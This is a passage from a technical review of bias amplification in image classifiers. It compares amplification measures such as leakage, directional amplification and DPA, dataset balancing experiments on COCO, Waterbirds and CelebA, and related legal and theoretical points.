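Separate classifiers did less well in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues. Compared with well-tuned ordinary training, the classifiers clearly narrowed the gap between groups on two of seven datasets and raised the overall score on one. On Facet the gap grew from 4.31 to 6.17 points. On Waterbirds accuracy fell from 85.63% to 74.64%, and the gap grew from 2.87 to 20.38 points. Unlike domain-independent training, the version in the benchmark needs to know the group of each new image. If each classifier handles only its own group,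 nothing cancels the skew it has learned. For example, a classifier trained on water backgrounds learns that almost every bird is a water bird. That would explain the drop on Waterbirds, although Tan and colleagues did not test it.

None of these experiments measured leakage on jointly balanced data, and domain-independent training would probably not solve the problem found in such data in 2019. In the invented example with unrecorded children, two thirds of the people pictured with a child are cooking, among both women and men. Both layers would therefore learn to associate children with cooking, and adding their scores would not remove that association. The model would still predict "cooking" far more often for women than for men. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues' joint loss could at least penalise this difference, because it compares the number of positive predictions in each group.

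### Reporting results by group

Even without changing the model, developers can measure its performance separately for each group, as *Gender Shades* did for face classifiers. Meister and colleagues recommend this and also suggest splitting the results by other features that correlate with gender. A scene classifier might perform equally well on images of men and women overall but regularly misclassify one kind of scene when it contains a woman.

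A gap in such a report does not necessarily mean the model is flawed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will generally still perform better for some than for others, because their data differ. In COCO, for instance, men take up less of the picture than women on average, so a model might miss more of the objects they are holding. Comparing men and women who fill the same share of the picture would show how much of the gap is due to size.

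Equal results can also mislead. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four recent models that process several kinds of media, including video. Their accuracy at recognising people's actions varied little between demographic groups, with a standard deviation below 2.3 percentage points, but between 65.6% and 88.3% of their answers were "standing". A model that gives almost everyone the same answer can look fair without recognising much, so reports by group need to include predictions as well as accuracy.

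### Group labels, the law and binary gender

Group-aware methods need group labels, which critics count against them, but joint balancing and adversarial debiasing need them too. Reporting results by group requires labels only for the test images, and domain-independent training requires them only for the training images. Developers can also have the network infer the group. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues did this in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) on CelebA, where a network can recognise the recorded gender with about 98% accuracy.

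Inference is riskier with everyday photographs. If a network can tell men from women by the colour of the background, its gender predictions may partly reflect whether someone is on a sports field. Meister and colleagues call the category such a classifier predicts nearly incoherent. A correction based on those predictions could treat a woman playing football as a man.

The legal objection is more serious. US law distinguishes disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group, from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate treatment can be unlawful even when it is meant to remedy disparate impact. Lohaus and colleagues cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, that prohibits different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests.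 EU law allows more leeway. These rules matter far more for systems that score job applicants than for systems that detect household objects in photographs.

Lohaus and colleagues reply that some supposedly neutral methods also treat groups differently. They trained networks on CelebA with a penalty for departing from demographic parity. The networks did not receive anyone's gender or age when making predictions. Yet in 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover from the representation. The networks were apparently satisfying parity by separating the groups and treating them differently.

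To make this explicit, they trained a network with two outputs, f for the task and g for the protected attribute, and combined them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ g(x) + a₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ shift the score according to the inferred group so that the groups' prediction rates are close enough. This model, which uses group information explicitly, was about as accurate as the penalised one at the same level of parity, and the two made very similar decisions on some tasks.

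The reply does not show that group-aware methods are lawful, since Lohaus and colleagues conclude that both kinds of method are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the US. They also did not test methods that remove the attribute from the representation, and do not expect their findings to apply to such methods. Adversarial debiasing, which is one of these, may therefore have a legal advantage where it works.

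Group-aware methods also require sorting people into fixed categories. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that computer vision research has studied gender only as binary, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments reinforce the idea that it is. Domain-independent training does not assign new people to a category, but it still needs a category for everyone in the training data. More categories can be added, but each needs its own prediction layer and enough images to train it. Covering every combination of two genders, seven racial groups and three age bands would require 42 layers. Sharing the rest of the network reduces the data each group needs, but Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues leave open how finely to divide people. Wang, Qinami and colleagues also leave open what to do when a characteristic has no clear categories.

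## Does the amplification found in balanced data depend on how it is measured?

The claim that balanced data is not enough depends largely on one result from Wang and colleagues, who measured about ten points of bias amplification on COCO both before and after balancing. Other measures of amplification give different results. Two of the best known are always zero on exactly balanced data, however stereotyped the model's predictions are.

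### The 2017 measure and what it found

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues scored how strongly a label o leans towards a group g by the group's share of the images with that label:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that show both o and g, and the sum runs over all groups. For women and cooking in imSitu, the score rose from 0.66 in the training images to 0.84 in the model's predictions. To get an average, the researchers added up the changes in score for every pair of label and group whose training score was above one half, then divided by the number of labels.

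The average amplification was 0.050 for activities in imSitu and 0.036 for objects in COCO. Labels that were more skewed toward one gender in the training data tended to be amplified more. Among labels with a training score above 0.7, the average was 0.072 in imSitu and 0.081 in COCO. For example, the people "tuning" an instrument or machine were 87.8% men in the training data and 100% men in the predictions.

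These models predicted gender as well as the activity or object, and the formula compares these predictions with each other. Errors in either prediction can therefore make a model score as amplifying bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the released COCO predictions and found that this had affected the results. Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labelled 78% of the people in keyboard images as men. The model actually underpredicted keyboards for men, predicting them in only 0.20% of the images of men when 0.32% contained one.

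The 2017 measure also gets the direction of the bias wrong for ovens. Ovens in COCO are associated with women, because men appear in 56% of the oven images but make up about 71% of all the people in the dataset. The measure treats ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10.

The average amplification on COCO also depended on the model's classification threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the model predicted the true share, amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction method that Zhao and colleagues had proposed reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the average amplification therefore seems to have come from the model predicting "man" too often. Some objects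 may still have been amplified, because increases for some labels can cancel decreases for others in the average. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) demonstrates this weakness in both this measure and its 2021 successor.

### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a measure that gives one number for the influence of group on task (predicting "cooking" because the person is a woman) and another for the influence of task on group (predicting "woman" because the person is cooking):

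BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [yΔ − (1 − y)Δ]

The sum runs over every pair of group a and label t, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and labels. The switch y is 1 if a and t occur together more often than they would by chance, P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. This corrects the oven problem, because it takes account of how common each group is. Δ is the change between data and predictions:

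- group to task: Δ = P(model predicts t | group is a) − P(label is t | group is a)
- task to group: Δ = P(model predicts a | label is t) − P(group is a | label is t)

In the invented set of 400 photographs from the first section, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are cooking. Suppose a model predicts "cooking" for 85% of the women and 15% of the men. For women, y is 1 and Δ is +0.10. For men, y is 0 and Δ is −0.10, which the formula changes to +0.10. "Not cooking" also gives +0.10 for both groups, so group-to-task amplification is 0.10.

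To test the measure, Wang and Russakovsky trained networks to predict both objects and gender on the unbalanced COCO data, with the people visible, partly masked or fully masked. They trained five networks for each condition and reported 95% confidence intervals:

| | 2017 measure | Group to task | Task to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People visible | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 |
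| Partly masked | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 |
| Fully masked | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

By the 2017 measure, hiding people appears to make the models more biased. The directional figures show that this increase comes from task-to-group amplification, which rises because a network that can't see the person has to infer gender from objects and surroundings. The effect of gender on object predictions falls.

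The group-to-task figure with people visible is the most relevant to the 2019 dispute. It is indistinguishable from zero, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 9.93 points of amplification on the same collection of photographs. The networks differ, and the 2021 networks also predicted gender, but the measures differ too. The directional measure averages over the model's yes-or-no decisions about each object separately. The 2019 attacker received the scores for all the objects together and could use any pattern in them. A model could therefore amplify little in its decisions about individual objects and still reveal a good deal about gender.

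### Why the directional measure is zero on balanced data

The 2017 measure counts only pairs with a score above one half. No pair in a jointly balanced dataset scores that high, so the result is zero.

The directional measure has a similar problem. With exact joint balance, P(a, t) equals P(a)P(t), so y is 0 for every pair and the formula reduces to

BiasAmp = −(1 / |A||T|) Σ Δ

Take a yes-or-no label and count both of its values, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, do. For either group a,

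Δ(a, cooking) + Δ(a, not cooking)
= [P(model predicts cooking | a) + P(model predicts not cooking | a)] − [P(cooking | a) + P(not cooking | a)]
= 1 − 1 = 0

The model takes from "not cooking" whatever it adds to "cooking", so the total is zero for any model. The total is also zero in the other direction, because the predicted shares of women and men among images with a given label add up to 1.

In the earlier example with unrecorded children, half of the women and half of the men were cooking, but the model predicted "cooking" for 45% of the women and 15% of the men. The four changes are −0.05 and +0.05 for women, and −0.35 and +0.35 for men, so they add up to zero even though the predictions differ by 30 percentage points between the genders.

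Counting only "cooking" and leaving out "not cooking" would not help. The measure would then be 0.20 in this example, but it would also be 0.20 if the model predicted "cooking" for 30% of each gender. It would only measure how far the model under-predicts cooking overall.

Real datasets are seldom exactly balanced, and the sign of the measure then depends on chance. Suppose 101 of the 200 women and 99 of the 200 men are cooking, and the model still predicts "cooking" for 45% and 15%. Cooking now counts as female, and the measure is +0.145. If 99 women and 101 men are cooking, cooking counts as male, and the same predictions give −0.155. In the balanced COCO, where the ratio of men to women was within 8% of equality for each object, the sign for an object would depend on which gender happened to appear with it slightly more often. Positive and negative values would tend to cancel when averaged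 over dozens of objects.

Measuring zero amplification on balanced data is therefore no evidence that a model is unbiased. Hall and colleagues trained networks on small images of clothes and other objects, and created two artificial groups by turning some of the images into negatives. When the groups were unrelated to the labels, they found no amplification and explained that there was no bias to amplify. That may well be true of their images, since they assigned the negatives at random within each label, but this measure would have been zero whether or not the model was biased.

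### Scores for the model, yes-or-no labels for the data

Leakage avoids this problem because it does not need an existing association in the labels, but it has another problem. To measure model leakage, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's raw scores, the continuous numbers that the network computes before converting them into probabilities. They gave it only yes-or-no labels to measure dataset leakage. A score contains more information than a yes-or-no label, so some of the difference between model leakage and dataset leakage could come from the format.

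In an extreme invented case, a model trained on jointly balanced photographs recognises cooking perfectly. It scores images of cooking 3 if they show a woman and 2 if they show a man, and scores other images −2 for a woman and −3 for a man. With a cut-off at zero, every decision is correct and gives no information about gender. But an attacker that receives the scores can identify everyone's gender, because 3 and −2 always mean a woman. Amplification would be 50 points if measured from the scores and zero if measured from the decisions.

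Wang and colleagues' random label flips do not correct for this. The flips give the labels the same F1 as the model, but F1 depends only on the model's decisions, and the flipped labels are still yes or no.

The format of a model's output can't add information about gender that the image lacks, and leakage through scores can matter. For example, a search engine that ranks photographs by their "cooking" score would put the women first. But leakage through scores is a weaker finding than biased decisions. A classifier can recover race from X-rays better than chance even using the features of a network with random weights (see the first section). A list of 79 continuous scores could also carry traces of a person's appearance that have little to do with what the model learned about forks or skis. Balancing wouldn't remove these traces, which could explain why amplification hardly changed.

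The labels and the model's outputs differ more in format on imSitu, where the true label is a single verb and the model gives every verb a score. Amplification was about twice as high on imSitu as on COCO, which is consistent with format mattering, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

A simple check would be to convert the scores into decisions, retrain the attacker, and compare the result with the flipped labels. Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's layers and the amount of its training data, but not the kind of input, and nobody appears to have published the comparison since. Until someone does, the ten points on COCO are better read as an upper estimate of how far the model's decisions amplify the association.

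### The smaller balanced dataset

The other doubt is about size, because the balanced COCO had only about a quarter of the original training images. Hall and colleagues found that the amount of training data affects amplification, and that models trained on very small or very large sets seemed to amplify bias less. If the balanced COCO was small enough to reduce amplification, models trained on a full-sized balanced set would amplify bias more than Wang and colleagues measured. But Hall and colleagues used artificial groups, skewed data and the directional measure, so their result is only a rough guide to leakage in photographs of people.

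The intermediate datasets from 2019 are more informative. When Wang and colleagues allowed each object to appear up to twice as often with one gender as with the other, they still kept 15,473 COCO images, about two thirds of the total, and F1 fell by only 1.8 points, to 51.95. This removed most of the association between labels and gender. Leakage from the unaltered labels fell from 67.72% to 56.77%, a drop of about 60% in the leakage above chance. Yet amplification barely changed, from 9.93 points to 9.73.

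The fully balanced imSitu also kept about 60% of its images and showed no drop in amplification, so data loss is probably not the main reason balancing failed to reduce leakage amplification. A comparison with an equally small, unbalanced COCO sample would settle this, but nobody seems to have published one. The format problem is more serious because it affects every row of the 2019 results.

### Other objections to the leakage measure

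In *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, an early version of their *DPA* paper, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) make four objections to leakage amplification.

They object that the measure has no direction, meaning it does not show whether a model predicts "cooking" because the image shows a woman or "woman" because the image shows cooking. This matters for models that predict gender, but much less for the main 2019 result, because those models predicted only objects or activities. The attacker's target was the recorded gender, which the model could not change, so any extra association had to come from the object or activity predictions.

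They also object that leakage amplification ignores how biased the data was to begin with. A rise from 55% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, although the first is proportionally larger. They would divide the difference by the sum of the two leakages. With the 2019 figures, this measure rises after balancing from 0.076 to 0.089 on COCO and from 0.153 to 0.169 on imSitu, so balancing does not reduce amplification on a relative scale either. But balancing lowers the leakage of the labels, so the same absolute excess produces a higher relative score. The relative score also does not reflect the seven-point fall in total model leakage on COCO.

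Tokas and colleagues' remaining objections are that the scale changes with how the attacker is scored, and that the result depends on the attacker's design. If dataset leakage stayed the same, amplification on the original COCO would range from 8.0 to 10.5 points across the seven attackers that Wang and colleagues tried. The differences are noticeable, but all of these values are far from zero. The choice of score matters more, including in Tokas and colleagues' own tests.

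### Directional predictability amplification

The alternative from Tokas and colleagues combines the attacker from the leakage measure with the two directions from the 2021 measure. For the influence of group on task, an attacker receives the person's group and predicts the task label. Its success on the true labels is Ψ_D, and the success of another attacker on the model's predictions is Ψ_M. Then

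DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

To measure the influence of task on group, both attackers receive the true task labels. One predicts the recorded gender and the other predicts the gender that the model assigned. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that the assigned gender is easier to predict than the recorded gender.

In their experiments, the attacker's success is 1 divided by its cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the attacker gives the right answers higher probabilities. In the example with unrecorded children, gender doesn't help predict who is really cooking, so the best attacker gives "cooking" a probability of 50%. Its cross-entropy is 0.693 and its success is 1.44. The model predicts "cooking" for 45% of the women and 15% of the men, so its predictions are easier to guess from gender. The attacker's cross-entropy falls to 0.555 and its success rises to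 1.80. DPA is therefore 0.11, while the 2017 and 2021 measures are both zero.

However, DPA can be positive even when group has no effect on the model's predictions. If the model predicted "cooking" for 30% of the women and 30% of the men, an attacker could predict its output better than a coin toss by saying "probably not cooking", and DPA would be 0.06. More than half of the 0.11 in the example therefore comes from the model predicting "cooking" too rarely, rather than from the difference between women and men. Tokas and colleagues count this overall skew as bias, but someone who wants to know whether a model treats women and men differently should not count it.

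For their test on photographs, they trained the gender-predicting networks described earlier on COCO images in which 12 objects were exactly balanced, covering more and more of each person. Task-to-group DPA rose from 0.023 when people were visible to 0.104 when a rectangle covered each person. The 2017 and 2021 measures stayed at zero throughout, as the derivation predicts. The DPA values were much smaller with VGG16, a different network, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

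The result shows that DPA can detect a change in balanced data that the older measures miss. It is less clear how much of the rise reflects reliance on objects. When the person is hidden, the network may also guess one gender more often, which would raise DPA by itself. Setting the threshold so that the network predicts equal numbers of women and men, as Wang and Russakovsky recommend, would separate this effect from reliance on objects.

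### Why leakage amplification was near zero this time

Tokas and colleagues also computed leakage amplification on their balanced COCO images and found values near zero, where Wang and colleagues had found ten points. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Tokas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Balance of the training data | How much of the person was visible |
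| Main prediction of interest | Objects | Gender |
| Objects in the balanced set | 79, each within 8% of equality | 12, each exactly equal |
| Attacker's score | Accuracy | 1 / cross-entropy |

The attacker has far fewer combinations from which to infer gender with 12 objects than with 79. Exact equality also removes the small imbalances that remained in the 2019 data.

The attacker's score makes a large gap in accuracy look small. If each 2019 attacker had given all its guesses a probability equal to its accuracy, accuracies of 63.22% and 52.85% on the balanced COCO would become scores of about 1.52 and 1.45. The ten-point difference in accuracy would then be a difference of only 0.07 in score.

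Cross-entropy can also fail as a test of leakage. *TEMPER* (2026), which tests a method for removing gender and ethnicity from face representations, reports that a neural-network attacker memorised the people it had trained on. Its cross-entropy on new people was then worse than that of guessing from group frequencies alone. *TEMPER* concludes that such a result does not show whether the attribute is present, and relies mainly on balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracies on each group. An overconfident attacker can guess right more often than chance and still have a poor cross-entropy, because that loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The same could have happened on COCO.

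One also shouldn't expect leakage to rise as DPA did. Leakage measures how much the object predictions reveal about the person's recorded gender. Covering people removes gender cues, so if anything it should lower leakage, as it did in the 2019 experiments. The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence against the 2019 result, but they show that balanced data doesn't always give a positive value.

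### Extension to captions

Any of these measures can miss associations outside the labels it receives. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) extended the predictability approach to image captions by giving the attacker a whole sentence with the gendered words masked. The paper balanced gender and objects in human-written captions but skewed the verbs. For example, captions about men and beds used "lay" more often than "sit", and captions about women did the reverse. Neither the 2021 measure nor DPA detected bias, because gender and objects were balanced. The caption measure's score rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the verb split for each gender went from 30:20 to 45:5.

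### Which conclusions hold

No measure provides evidence that balanced labels make a model's predictions independent of gender. Leakage and DPA have both shown amplification in balanced sets of photographs, and the scores of zero from the 2017 and 2021 measures can't be evidence against those results.

The evidence is most consistent for models that predict gender. Both the 2021 measure on unbalanced data and DPA on balanced data show that these models rely more on objects and surroundings when researchers hide the person. This is unsurprising, and many applications can avoid the problem by not predicting gender.

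The 2019 claim, which is about object and activity recognisers that never predict gender, has narrower support. Leakage is the only measure by which balancing leaves their amplification about as high as before, and that result comes from comparing continuous scores with yes-or-no labels. The direction of the finding is probably right, because model leakage of 63% on balanced COCO means that some information about gender reached the output. The ten-point figure and the conclusion that balancing does nothing to reduce amplification are much less certain.

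On jointly balanced test images, each object is equally common with women and men, so a model free of this bias should predict it about equally often for both. A more direct test of decisions would compare the two prediction rates for each object, average the absolute gaps, and repeat the calculation with shuffled gender labels to see how large the gaps would be by chance. If the real gaps were no larger than the shuffled ones, the 2019 leakage would lie in the scores or in combinations of objects, and users who see only whether the model detected a single object, such as a fork, would have little to worry about.

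## Does balancing work when the misleading feature is known?

When balancing fails on photographs of people, researchers have trouble finding out why, because photographs of women and men differ in many unrecorded ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by using images with one known misleading feature. They either add the feature themselves and set its exact correlation with the label, or use benchmarks in which every image is also labeled for that feature.

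### Inverted images as artificial groups

Hall and colleagues added the misleading feature by turning some images into negatives, so the two groups were negatives and ordinary images. The images came from Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of animals, plants and objects. The researchers split the classes at random into a "yes" half and a "no" half, and trained networks to tell which half an image came from.

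Hall and colleagues set the correlation between inversion and the answer with a number ε between 0 and 0.5, inverting a share of 0.5 − ε of the "yes" images and 0.5 + ε of the "no" images. At ε = 0, inversion gives no information about the answer. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the "yes" images and 80% of the "no" images are inverted, so a network that responded only to inversion would be right 80% of the time. At ε = 0.5, it would always be right.

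They measured amplification from group to task with Wang and Russakovsky's directional formula. Amplification was zero at ε = 0 and consistently positive at intermediate values. On Fashion MNIST, it generally grew with ε until inversion almost determined the correct label, then returned to zero because a perfect correlation can't be amplified.

Amplification grew with ε even though a higher ε leaves less room for it. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the ordinary images are "yes", so a network that predicted "yes" for all of them would have an amplification score of only 0.20. At ε = 0.1, the same predictions would score 0.40. The networks must therefore have relied more on inversion as it became a better guide to the answer.

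Hall and colleagues then varied the networks' depth, width and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits what a network can fit. Each time, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to extract, while large ones can use both inversion and the object, which makes them more confident. The weight decay that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone can leave some avoidable amplification.

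Varying the amount of training data produced the opposite pattern. Hall and colleagues trained on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, with the same number of weight updates each time, and amplification was highest at intermediate sizes. They attribute the low amplification on very small sets to overfitting, since a network that has learned incidental details of a few images may miss the real correlation and so can't exaggerate it.

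### Why it matters which is easier to recognise

Amplification also changed a lot during training. At ε = 0.3 it was strongest in the first epochs and then declined, with small rises whenever the researchers lowered the learning rate. Early on, the network was accurate on images that fitted the correlation and very inaccurate on those that didn't. Inversion is much easier to recognise than the object, so using it is the fastest way to lower the loss. But inversion is misleading for a fifth of the images, so the network has to learn about the objects to reduce the loss further.

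To test this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the task and the group, so that the network classified images as inverted or not and the object determined the group. Early in training, its predictions were now less tied to the group than the labels were, the reverse of the earlier amplification.

In a second test, they overlaid two photographs, one determining the label and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification was negative when the group photograph was faint. It began to rise once that photograph was more visible than the other, and became positive as its visibility increased further. Together, the two tests are good evidence that, in these datasets, amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

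### The zero result on balanced data

The lack of amplification at ε = 0 is not evidence that balancing works, because the directional formula guarantees this result on exactly balanced data. Bell and Sagun (2022) also note in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* that the result follows from how the measure defines amplification.

The random inversion gives a separate reason to expect unbiased predictions. Training does not reward a response to inversion at ε = 0, because the two groups differ in nothing else that could help with the task. The experiment didn't test this expectation. Hall and colleagues published accuracies by label and group for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0, where they would have shown whether the network answered "yes" equally often for both groups.

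Schrouff and colleagues ran a similar experiment with measures that can detect bias in balanced data. They left the green cross out of their digit task, so the colour of the noise at the top of the image was the only misleading feature.

| | Colour correlated with label | Jointly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images like the training set (%) | 93.7 | 87.1 |
| Accuracy when colour is uninformative (%) | 71.7 | 88.0 |
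| Accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour (%) | 38.0 | 83.6 |
| Accuracy at recovering colour from the representation (%) | 99.6 | 48.6 |

Balancing worked very well here. Performance on the worst combination improved by more than 45 points, and a separate classifier could no longer use the network's representation to tell the two colours apart, even though they are easy to distinguish in the image.

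A more recent experiment with coloured digits supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, argue for training on smaller, better-chosen datasets. They gave each digit its own colour in 99% of the images and trained classifiers on subsets of 100 to 50,000 images, which they chose at random, reweighted or balanced. They report that curating the subset made the classifier depend less on colour, and that the gains were larger when the original correlation was stronger.

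Wilson and colleagues call this a toy example, and their balancing seems to be only partial. They used equal numbers of images with and without their digit's usual colour. Half the images of each digit would then still have its usual colour, so guessing the digit from colour alone would be right about half the time, against 10% for random guessing. Joint balance would require every colour to be equally common with every digit. Only 1% of the 50,000 images, or 500, lack the usual colour, so a balanced subset of more than 1,000 has to include altered copies.

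### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds and the hair-colour task in CelebA are the usual benchmarks for this problem. In Waterbirds the misleading feature is the background, and in CelebA it is gender, since far more women than men in the training set are blond. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and feature the model classifies worst.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared several kinds of balancing with more elaborate methods. One of these was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight during training to the combinations with the highest loss. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs:

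| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Labels balanced by subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Labels balanced by oversampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Joint balance by oversampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Joint balance by subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

Joint balancing helped on both benchmarks and did about as well as group DRO. This is surprising because it used so little data. The rarest combination in Waterbirds is water birds on land, with 56 images. (The paper's table swaps land and water, as the class sizes given by LaBonte and colleagues show.) Subsampling every combination to 56 leaves 224 of 4,795 images. In CelebA, the 1,387 images of blond men limit the balanced set to 5,548 of 162,770. COCO lost a much smaller share of its images in the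 2019 experiments, yet recognition suffered badly.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Telling two kinds of bird apart, or blond hair from other hair, is far easier than recognising 79 objects, especially for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues suggest the benchmarks may be too easy.

The gains over ordinary training are only four to six points because the baseline was strong. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for every method, including ordinary training, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Choosing this way requires labels for the misleading feature. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 for joint subsampling across these two benchmarks and two text datasets.

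Baselines in other work can be much lower. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, a short report from 2026, describes a method that guesses which training images are exceptions and gives them more weight. It reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run, which is still below what Idrissi and colleagues got from ordinary training with careful tuning.

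Long training also hurt subsampling less than oversampling. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average with joint subsampling and by 12 with joint oversampling. The difference has a mathematical explanation for linear classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly. With enough training and no regularisation, they converge to a boundary that depends only on the examples nearest to it, so giving an example more weight doesn't move the boundary, but discarding examples can. Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks, which aren't linear.

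### When balancing a known feature is not enough

Schrouff and colleagues also balanced CelebA but got a less encouraging result. They used 4,096 training images and a different network. On balanced test images, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, while overall accuracy was 83.9%. A separate classifier could still recover gender from the representation 70.9% of the time, down from 86.8%. Pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but did not clearly bring the model closer to equalized odds.

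Differences in the network and tuning probably explain part of the gap from Idrissi and colleagues' 85.6%. But the model's remaining errors still differed by gender, even though the researchers knew about gender and had balanced the data for it. After testing other explanations, Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another, unrecorded feature was the most likely cause. They reached this conclusion by elimination, because they found no other labelled attribute with a strong correlation in the balanced data. Several weak correlations could together have caused the difference.

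They also worked out when joint balancing is guaranteed to work, assuming that the network learns the best possible predictor for the balanced data. Two conditions on the original data are sufficient:

- Among images with the same label, the features that properly indicate the label are unrelated to the protected attribute or other known factor.
- Among images with the same value of that factor, everything else in the picture is unrelated to the label and to those proper features.

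The coloured noise meets both conditions, but the green cross in their earlier experiment didn't meet the second, and neither would a child in a kitchen whom the dataset doesn't record. For balancing to work, the network also has to learn a representation that lets its last layer separate the proper features from the rest, and balancing can't ensure that.

A subtler failure occurs when the misleading feature depends on both the label and the known factor. In another version of the digit task, the label and the known factor were each 0 or 1, and the noise was blue if either was 1. Balancing the two puts a quarter of the images in each combination. Every image with red noise then has a label of 0, while images with blue noise are twice as likely to have a label of 1 as 0. A network that used colour alone would be right 75% of the time on this balanced data. When Schrouff and colleagues tested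 a trained network on images in which colour no longer depended on the label, its accuracy was 67.2% overall and zero on the worst combination.

Adding a penalty to the training loss fixed this case by pushing the model's output to be independent of the known factor within each label. When the green cross was present, the penalty made the results worse, and performance on the worst combination fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues think the network came to rely on the cross alone. Balancing and feature removal worked well together in the 2019 experiments, but evidently they can also interfere with each other.

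### Balanced groups that are not equally difficult

A model can do worse on one of two equally large groups, even without a misleading feature, because that group is harder to learn. Bell and Sagun asked whether training on both groups together widens the gap. They trained one network on each group separately and took the difference in test accuracy as the expected gap. They then trained a single network on both groups and divided its gap by the expected one. A ratio above 1 means joint training favours the easier group.

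The artificial groups were pairs of classes from CIFAR-100. An easy group might contain flowers and aquatic mammals, and a hard one medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to give one label to the first class in each pair and another to the second. The groups were equal in size and unrelated to the label. Across 30 such tasks, the ratio was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a small early network. LeNet's apparent fairness is not a strong reason to prefer it, because the simple models were inaccurate on every group. Making ResNet-18 wider brought the ratio close to 1.

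Bell and Sagun then used FairFace, a dataset of photographs of people's faces. They balanced the racial groups in size and age distribution, and trained ResNet-18 to classify age. The model did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than expected from training a model on each group separately. For faces labelled white, the gaps with other groups were smaller than expected.

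Imbalance in the other direction did help. Adding the discarded Black faces, which made this group about 1.6 times as large as the others, reduced the gaps. Drawing the existing Black faces twice as often also helped, though less. Equal numbers may therefore be the wrong target if the aim is equal accuracy, as some of the face recognition experiments also suggested. However, this finding concerns unequal errors and is little evidence of whether predictions follow a stereotype.

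### What theory adds

Theorists have tried to explain both the slow learning of small groups and the gaps between equal ones. For small groups, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part:

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. They assume that the minority part has a gentle slope throughout the region of interest and, near the majority part's flat points, little curvature compared with the majority part. They also assume that the curvature changes smoothly. Under these conditions, every solution of the full problem lies close to a solution of the majority's problem alone, which they call a stereotypical predictor. Training can move towards the stereotypical predictor first and then take a long time to cover the short remaining distance to the full solution, because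 the slope there is so slight.

Their simplest example has a single weight, with L₁ = x²/2 and L₀ = 0.01(x − 1)²/2. The majority's solution is x = 0, and the full solution is about x = 0.0099. Starting from x = −2 with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's solution. It then takes about 450 more steps to cover 99% of the remaining distance of about 0.01 to the full solution.

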